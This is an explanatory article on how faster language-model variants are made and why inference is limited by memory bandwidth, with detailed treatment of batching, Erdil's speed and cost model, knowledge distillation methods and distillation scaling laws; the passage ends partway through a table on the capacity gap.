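# Faster variants of language models: distillation, quantisation and the pace of AI progress

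## What makes a language model slow, and what counts as faster?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and does not change afterwards. Inference means running the finished model. Most developers now sell each generation of model in several variants, with a large one for hard tasks and others that are faster or cheaper. How much faster a variant can be depends on what takes time during inference.

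### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that each token of a reply usually takes a separate run through the model, which is why answers from ChatGPT or Gemini stream onto the screen.

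Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the newest token by several large tables of weights. Each layer also has an attention step, which compares the newest token with the earlier ones. This step uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and its values. These stay the same once the chip has computed them, so the server keeps them in memory in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the conversation, and the chip rereads it for each new token it produces.

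A request goes through two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them in parallel and read the weights once for all of them. In decode, the chip produces the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured both phases on GPUs, the type of chip that runs most models. The bottleneck was arithmetic in prefill and, in decode, memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

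Decode matters more when models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, as reasoning models do. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that this increases the share of time spent on decode.

### Why memory limits decoding

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The weights fill 140 GB. An H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, holds 80 GB, so the model needs at least two of them. Each H100 reads its memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, and the pair together at 6.6. Every new token requires a full reading of the weights:

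140 GB ÷ 6,600 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

Each token therefore takes at least about 21 milliseconds. As long as each token needs its own pass through the model, one stream of text from this model on these two chips cannot run faster than about 47 tokens a second, however good the software is.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 140 billion operations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the peak of an H100 at 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so two chips could finish in 0.07 milliseconds. Their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The same calculation applies to small models. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a floor of about 7 milliseconds per token, or 145 tokens a second, for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, the H100's predecessor.

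Newer chips have not removed the imbalance. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. In a 2026 blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimated that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has instead stayed near 300 from the A100 through the H100 to the B100. On either account, a chip that serves one user at a time leaves nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused.

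### Batching

Providers avoid most of that waste by serving many users in the same pass. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch, so the reading time stays the same and only the arithmetic time grows. In the example above, reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the two times are equal at about 300 requests.

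Batching users together makes each token much cheaper. At the rental price Erdil assumes, $2 an hour for each H100, a single user on the two chips would pay about $24 per million tokens. With 300 users, the price drops to about 8 cents. Beyond 300, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the cost further, because arithmetic is now the bottleneck.

This calculation leaves out the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation and therefore a separate cache, so attention stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. (The two H100s would also run out of room: the weights leave them only 20 GB for everybody's caches.) The textbook gives a simple formula for the shortest possible step while memory is the bottleneck:

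time per token = (batch size × KV cache per request + size of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model applies it to Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with about 8,000 tokens of context per request. The third column below is calculated from the second.

| Requests in batch | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, all streams |
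|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 201 | 201 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 82 | 659 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 49 | 788 |
| 64 | 69.3 | 14 | 923 |
| 240 | 249.1 | 4 | 964 |

Processing sixteen requests at once instead of one multiplies total output by about four and cuts each user's speed to a quarter. Larger batches would need more memory than the chips have, and would add little output anyway. These figures are theoretical best cases, and Llama 2 13B has an unusually large cache. With a cache a fifth of the size, the same chips would reach about 4,500 tokens a second at the largest batch.

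In practice, a server runs batches on a fixed schedule. Pope compares it to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds or so, full or not, so a request that just misses one waits at most 20 milliseconds for the next. The interval is roughly the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once.

Batch size also largely explains the "fast modes" that some coding services sell, which Dwarkesh Patel describes as 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. A "slow mode" at a deep discount is harder to offer, because in a large batch each user's share of the cost of reading the weights is already close to zero. Making the batch larger still doesn't reduce the arithmetic and cache reading that each request needs.

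### Speed, throughput, price and time per task

"Faster" can thus refer to different quantities, which don't always improve together. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in a single stream, as one user or software agent experiences it. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces for all users together. Providers pay for chips by the hour, so throughput largely determines the cost per token. In the table above, each row has higher throughput and lower serial speed than the row before it.

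Price follows cost to some extent, but it also includes the provider's margin and its guesses about demand. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because decode uses less of the chips' available arithmetic than prefill does. Erdil estimates that decoding a 70-billion-parameter model at a practical speed uses about 17% of it, against perhaps 50% or more in prefill, and infers that input should be about three times cheaper. In July 2026, Google's list price for Gemini 3.6 Flash was $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, five times as much.

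Users usually care about how long a task takes, which depends on how many tokens the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates time per task by dividing the tokens a model writes, including hidden reasoning, by its output speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), Google's small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took 0.6 minutes per task, down from 1.0 for the previous Flash-Lite, and scored 11 points higher on the company's index of benchmarks. Its cost per task rose from 4 cents to 9 because Google had raised the price per token. Most of the time saved seems to have come from writing fewer tokens, since the average task took 13,000 output tokens instead of 20,000. Output speed changed much less, from roughly 330 tokens a second for the old model, calculated by dividing tokens by minutes, to a measured 350 for the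 new one.

The number of tokens can vary just as widely within one model, because developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google* page listed Gemini 4 Neon at 3.8 minutes per task on its lowest setting and 23.6 minutes on its highest, with index scores of 44 and 61. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave a sister model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the same drawing task at two settings. It wrote 5,311 tokens at one, which cost 4 cents, and 31,477 at the other, which cost 24 cents.

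In November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed to include the wait for the first token, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. This makes the figure lower than it would be under the old definition, so comparisons over time need some care.

### Erdil's model of speed and cost

The two-chip example suggests an easy way to go faster: use more chips. Twenty chips hold a tenth as much of the model each as two do, and finish reading it in a tenth of the time. Erdil's model, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, explains why this stops working. It divides the time for each token into four components:

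- arithmetic;
- reading and writing memory;
- sending data between chips;
- latency, the fixed delay that comes with every operation or exchange between chips, however small.

The fixed delay limits how fast a model can run. When chips split a model, each computes part of every result, and they have to combine the parts before the next multiplication can start, about four times per layer. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for each exchange on a standard eight-chip machine under a common communication protocol, even for a single byte of data. Without these delays, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple the speed, without limit.

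For a given model and chip, Erdil computes the speed and cost of many combinations of chip count and batch size and keeps the best ones, which form a curve of speed against cost. On the curve for Llama 3 70B at 2 bytes per weight, eight H100s generate 69 tokens a second at $0.52 per million tokens, and thirteen generate 83 tokens a second at $0.70. That is 20% more speed for about 35% more money, and further gains in speed cost progressively more. At the low-cost end of the curve, keeping the chips' arithmetic units fully occupied would bring the cost down to about $0.11 per million tokens.

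A simplified version of the model, which ignores the time for sending data and keeps only the delays, produces rules that fit on a line. With L layers, G chips, weights of W bytes and a bandwidth of B per chip, and a delay of one microsecond per hop between chips, the time per token is

8L × (√G − 1) microseconds + W ÷ (G × B)

Adding chips reduces the time spent reading the weights but increases the time spent on exchanges between chips. The 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, is fastest with 26 chips. Reading the weights then takes 1.6 milliseconds and the exchanges take 2.6, so the model can generate at most 234 tokens a second. With 52 chips, that maximum would fall to about 209.

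At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to L^(2/3) × (W ÷ B)^(1/3), which gives the two rules. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth (B), so doubling the bandwidth makes a model only about 26% faster. A larger model has more bytes to read (W), which contributes a cube root, and usually more layers (L), which means more exchanges. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, these two effects together make speed fall with the square root of model size.

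By this rule, a model four times smaller runs about twice as fast, since the square root of four is two. On the same two H100s, a 17.5-billion-parameter model is four times as fast, with a floor of 5.3 milliseconds instead of 21. But the provider of the larger model can spread it over more chips and recover part of the difference, so the speed advantage falls to about two times when each model runs on the hardware that suits it best. The minimum cost still falls by a factor of about four, because the arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters.

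The speedup also depends on how the model became smaller. In Erdil's formula, removing three quarters of a model's parameters while keeping all its layers makes it only about 1.6 times as fast, but removing three quarters of its layers and keeping its width makes it four times as fast.

The evidence for the rules is decent, though thin. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. From the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 runs at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion version and 56 for the 405-billion one, close to what the fastest providers on Nvidia chips achieved in 2024. The cube-root rule for bandwidth also fits well. Chips from the company Groq have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, which should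 make them 2.9 times as fast, and they were observed to be between two and three times as fast.

Erdil warns against giving this agreement too much weight, because the simplified model leaves out several effects that happen to cancel. In the full model, speed depends somewhat less on size. It predicts 69 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B and 35 for the 405-billion-parameter version, a ratio of 2.0, whereas square-root scaling would give 2.4.

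The rules also hold only if the provider can freely choose the number of chips and values speed more than economy. The model must be dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, whereas many recent models use only a fraction of theirs. The context must also be short. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of context, just reading the KV cache of the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 costs about $6 per million output tokens, and bandwidth then matters much more than a cube root would suggest. Much of the work software agents do today involves long contexts, so the square-root rule is best treated as a first estimate.

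There are four ways to make a faster variant of a language model. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Quantisation stores the same weights in fewer bits. A developer can also change the architecture so that the chip reads fewer weights or less cache for each token. Finally, a provider can serve the same weights differently, with smaller batches, other chips, or speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

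## How is a smaller model trained from a larger one?

In distillation, a smaller model, called the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The student is faster because it is smaller. By Erdil's square-root rule, an 8-billion-parameter student is about twice as fast as a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and training it without a teacher would not change its speed. Distillation improves the small model's answers, so people can use it for work that would otherwise need the large one.

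### Soft targets

The method is older than large language models. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small model could acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. They called this "model compression". According to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), the term "knowledge distillation" came from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

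Hinton's group worked with classifiers, models that choose among a fixed set of answers. A classifier computes a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that a teacher looks at a photograph of a car and produces these scores:

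| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label for a photograph of a car contains only the word "car". The teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, also show that mistaking the car for a garbage truck is much more reasonable than mistaking it for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues, who use a similar example, argue that the small probabilities given to wrong answers contain much of what a good model has learned about how things resemble each other. At temperature 1, these probabilities are often too small to affect training, so the developer raises the temperature of both models while the student learns, then sets the student's back to 1.

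The student learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q of the correct answer)

The soft-target term compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T, and is lowest when the two are equal. The label term uses the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight w on the label term. A higher temperature weakens the soft-target term's effect on the student's parameters, and the factor T² compensates for this.

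Soft targets allow training to correct a student that has swapped the scores of the two wrong answers, an error that the label term does not penalise. Say the student's scores are 4 for the car, 0 for the truck and 2 for the carrot. It still gives the car 87%, so the label term is the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The soft-target term, before weighting by 1 − w, is higher than for a perfect copy by 0.20 at temperature 1 and by 0.62 at temperature 2.

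Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It answered "3" too rarely as a result, but after they adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

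"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) describes distilling ten speech-recognition networks into a single network the size of one of them. A network of that size with ordinary training classified 58.9% of the audio frames correctly, while the ten together classified 61.1% correctly and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network kept more than 80% of the ten networks' advantage over the ordinary one and needed a tenth of their computation to run.

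A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 in the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba), so the same loss applies at every position. The amount of data is a problem, because a single text of 1,000 tokens involves 150 million probabilities, as Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*. Developers therefore usually keep only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

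### Training on text the teacher wrote

Training on soft targets requires the teacher's probabilities, but customers of a commercial model often see only its text. A developer can still train a student using text alone. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers and fine-tunes the student on them, training it to predict each next token as if people had written the answers.

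The student can learn the teacher's probabilities from sampled text because the teacher picks its tokens at random according to those probabilities. If the teacher gives one token 87% and another 12%, those tokens appear in about those proportions over many samples. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out that training on samples has the same objective, on average, as training on the full probabilities. Each sampled token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, so the student needs more text.

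The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known models of this kind in January 2025, together with its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned six open models on them. These models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% in a single attempt. The fine-tuned Qwen models' scores rose with size, from 28.9% for the smallest to 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not write out long reasoning, scored 9.3%.

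All six students started as pretrained models. Alibaba and Meta had already put them through the long first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge collection of text. Training on R1's samples then taught them a way of reasoning.

The students' speed advantage over R1 is also smaller than their sizes suggest. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at the same precision the 32-billion-parameter student takes up about a twentieth of the memory. But R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters), so the student saves little arithmetic per token, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student needs almost twice as much as R1. The 32-billion-parameter student is therefore much more useful to somebody with one or two GPUs, who can run it but not R1, than to a large provider with enough memory for R1.

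DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Fine-tuning the same base model on text generated by R1 gave 72.6% and 57.2%.

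Smaller models did even worse with reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. One 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved to 22.3%, but the distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 55.5%.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation gives excellent results in small models, whereas reinforcement learning on them takes enormous computing power and may still not match those results. This is a fair reading of the scores if a teacher model already exists. R1 got its reasoning ability mainly from reinforcement learning on a much larger model, and the comparison leaves out the computing power that took. The paper adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more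 reinforcement learning.

### On-policy distillation

Copying text works less well for longer outputs, because the student trains only on texts the teacher wrote, and these rarely contain the mistakes a small model makes. Once the student makes such a mistake, the text in front of it no longer resembles its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. Even if the student had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each token, it would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a 5,000-token solution without an error, so it has to learn how to recover. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a student can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

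On-policy distillation deals with the first problem by training the student on its own writing. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that chooses the actions.) Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes, for every token in it, the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
3. The training software takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the student's. This is the token's score.
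4. The software adjusts the student's weights so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the score is +0.18. If the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −3.9, and the update makes the student much less likely to write that token there again. The teacher's probabilities are based on the same prompt and the student's own earlier tokens, so they show how to continue from what the student has actually written, including after a mistake.

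Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as simple arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. With reinforcement learning, the student would have received only the information that its answer was wrong.

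The teacher needs little compute because it processes the student's finished text in one pass, as in prefill, while the smaller model does the slow decoding. Scoring can also begin before a response is complete, because each token gets its own score.

The method needs a student that is already fairly good, because the teacher can't reward the right kind of token if the student never writes it. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on teacher-written text first, then switch to the student's own text.

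### Forward and reverse KL

On-policy distillation usually minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. A KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The result depends on which set comes first. With p for the teacher's probability of a token and q for the student's, the two versions are:

forward KL = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

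reverse KL = Σ q × log(q ÷ p)

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, while reverse KL uses the student's probability. Training on soft targets or on the teacher's text minimises forward KL.

For example, if a problem has two good solutions, a teacher might begin each one 49% of the time and make a mistake the other 2%. Student A begins the first solution 98% of the time, and the second solution and the mistake 1% each. Student B begins each of the three a third of the time. Forward KL is 1.58 for A and 0.32 for B, so minimising it strongly favours B, even though B makes the mistake a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.63 for A and 0.68 for B, so minimising it slightly favours A, which reliably begins one good solution.

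A student that matched the teacher exactly would bring both measures to zero, but a small model usually cannot do this. Reverse KL penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that it does not penalise the student for dropping alternatives that the teacher would also have used. Reverse KL therefore suits tasks in which one good answer is enough, but the student may lose some of the teacher's range.

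Which model generates the training text and which divergence to minimise are separate choices. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for engineering tasks, trains the student on text it generated itself, but still uses forward KL, computed from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and a single category for all other tokens.

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes several ways to compute reverse KL. The exact calculation covers the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation. Another version takes less because it covers only the student's most likely tokens. The most common version uses only the token that the student wrote, as in the four steps above, and relies on averaging over many tokens to give an accurate estimate.

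### What on-policy distillation costs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Alibaba made the six smaller models of its Qwen3 family by fine-tuning them on text from larger Qwen3 models, then running on-policy distillation with the 32-billion- or 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it also tried reinforcement learning in place of on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned student.

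| Training after the first phase | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours and gave higher scores on every benchmark in the comparison. As in DeepSeek's experiment, the hours exclude training the teacher. This matters less for a company that trains the large model anyway and spreads its cost over six students.

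The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also suggests that distillation lets a student solve new problems, whereas reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable on problems it can already solve. The evidence is the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the 2024 set, this share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation and stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning. That set has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem, as it is on the 2025 set. The idea may be right, but this is weak evidence for it.

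Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, got similar results with its own software. It first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher-written answers would have required about 2 million prompts.

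If the teacher's text already exists, on-policy distillation needs about a ninth of the computation that training on that text does. The reduction in GPU hours is closer to 18-fold, because GPUs can run the teacher's scoring efficiently in parallel. If the developer also has to generate the teacher's text, the reduction is about 30-fold.

These factors are less certain than the Qwen3 figures because they rely on extrapolating from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. The calculation also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the company used the finished Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and worked slightly better. A smaller teacher takes less compute to run, so the calculation overstates the compute that on-policy distillation used.

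The same company also reports a higher figure, 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning, from a different kind of experiment. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with smaller batches and shorter texts. The comparison shows how much faster a model can learn a strategy when a teacher scores every token, but the researchers still needed reinforcement learning to find that strategy.

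On-policy distillation has been less reliable in other experiments. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 0.6 billion improved the student's performance on logic puzzles at first, but performance collapsed midway through training. The student recovered but stayed below its teacher. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises another paper that found the common single-token version of the method brittle on long tasks. The compute savings in the Qwen3 comparison therefore show what a well-tuned run can achieve, but some runs will fail.

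In a small demonstration, Patiño and colleagues distilled Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 into Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for a phone. Before distillation, the small model refused to explain how to make a fire, while the large one gave safety warnings and then instructions. After 150 training steps, the small model also gave detailed instructions, and it produced its answer twice as fast as the large model on half as many GPUs.

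### Teachers no larger than the student

In that demonstration, the student was faster because it was smaller than its teacher, but many of the leading models of 2026 are the same size as their teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the site where most developers publish open models, reports that the teachers are usually versions of the student itself with extra training in one field.

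Reinforcement learning in several fields is hard to combine. A model trained on mathematics and then on programming, for example, tends to lose some of its mathematical skill. Developers therefore make several copies of one model, train each copy in a single field, and then use on-policy distillation to train one student from all of them.

DeepSeek used this method for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the method replaced the stage in which earlier models were trained on many kinds of task together through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student, which was trained to minimise a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from the teachers.

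DeepSeek computed reverse KL over the whole vocabulary because it found that the single-token version gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing every teacher's probabilities for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would have taken far too much memory, so DeepSeek stored the much smaller set of numbers from each teacher's last layer and recalculated the probabilities from them when needed.

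The phone maker Xiaomi did something similar with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the student before and after distillation and for the best teacher on each of twelve benchmarks. These are five of them:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
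| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student outscored the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, mostly by less than a point. This was possible partly because Xiaomi's method can add a reward for correct final answers to the teacher's scores, so the student is not limited to imitation. But on web research the student closed only about a third of its gap with the teacher, and its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi used the student as it was before distillation as the teacher in fields where it had no better one, including creative writing.

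Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teacher models, according to Hugging Face. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that learned from twelve. In that model's training, each prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers does not increase the total amount of text they have to score.

Distillation seems to work better when the teacher and student share an origin. *MOPD* (2026), a study of distillation from several teachers, replaced the specialist mathematics teacher of a 30-billion-parameter student with a stronger outside model of 235 billion parameters. Training became unstable, and in one version of the method, two benchmark scores that had been 52 and 65 with the original teacher fell below 1. This suggests that a stronger model is not always a better teacher, particularly when its writing style differs from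 the student's.

In self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model under different conditions. One approach gives the teacher information that the student lacks. Hugging Face reports that the coding company Cursor did this for Composer 2.5 by adding a hint about the desired behaviour to the teacher's prompt. The teacher then scored the student's text, and the student was trained on these scores until it behaved as if it had seen the hint. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same set-up to build lessons from earlier tasks into a model's weights.

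Another approach uses an older version of the model to restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company knowledge score to 41%. According to Hugging Face, the developers of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, used an earlier version in the same way after several rounds of reinforcement learning.

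Distillation does not make the model being trained produce tokens faster. MiMo-V2-Flash has 15 billion active parameters both before and after distillation, so the chips read as many weights and do as much arithmetic for each token. Users gain speed only if the improved model can replace a larger, slower one.

Tasks can still take less time if the student learns to write fewer tokens. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen3.5 model (35 billion parameters, 3 billion active) learned from a version of the same model that reasoned more briefly. The student adopted the shorter reasoning and kept its performance, without any reward for correct answers. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each of V4's reasoning settings, with different penalties for length, so that the finished model can answer either briefly or at length.

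## How close can a distilled model come to its teacher?

A distilled model usually performs better than an ordinary model of its size but worse than its teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, for example, came within about seven points of R1 on AIME 2024. The gap depends on the student's size, the amount of text it learns from and, less obviously, the teacher's quality.

### The distillation scaling law

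In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for a student's performance from about 700 distillation runs. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned language from scratch by matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas DeepSeek's students were already pretrained.

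The formula predicts a model's loss on text the model has not seen. Loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.24 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%.

The runs followed three protocols:

- **Varying the student.** Six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, taught students at four compute budgets. Within each budget, some students were large and saw little text, and others were small and saw more.
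- **Varying the teacher.** Students of four sizes, each with 20 tokens of text per parameter, learned from teachers that split four compute budgets between size and data in different ways.
- **Varying both.** Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, with at least four amounts of text for each size.

The group also fitted a formula for ordinary training, in which a model with N parameters learns from D tokens without a teacher:

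L(N, D) = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

E is about 1.22, the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula for a distilled student is longer:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ ÷ N_S^α′ + B′ ÷ D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens it is trained on, and the remaining letters are fitted constants.

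The formula adds a penalty for imperfect imitation to the teacher's loss. This penalty is the product of three factors. The first, L_T^(−c₀), grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The second, in square brackets, compares the teacher with what the student could achieve alone. It is close to 1 when the teacher is far ahead and falls towards zero as the teacher's advantage disappears. The third shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text.

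The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training data because, in the experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula for ordinary training predicts a loss of about 2.00 for both a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 130 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion. They should be equally good teachers, and the smaller one takes less than a third as much compute to run.

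The formula fits well, with errors of about 1% or less, but its penalty is always positive, so it doesn't allow for a student that beats its teacher. In the experiments, students larger than their teachers sometimes beat them, although they lost this advantage when they trained on much more of the teacher's output.

### The capacity gap

The penalty grows as the teacher improves, and at some point it grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. Beyond that point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which is known as the capacity gap. The published constants can be used to calculate where this happens for a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.240.

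| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.250 | 0.050 |
| 2.1 | 2.215 | 0.115 |
| 2.0 | 2.205 | 0.205 |
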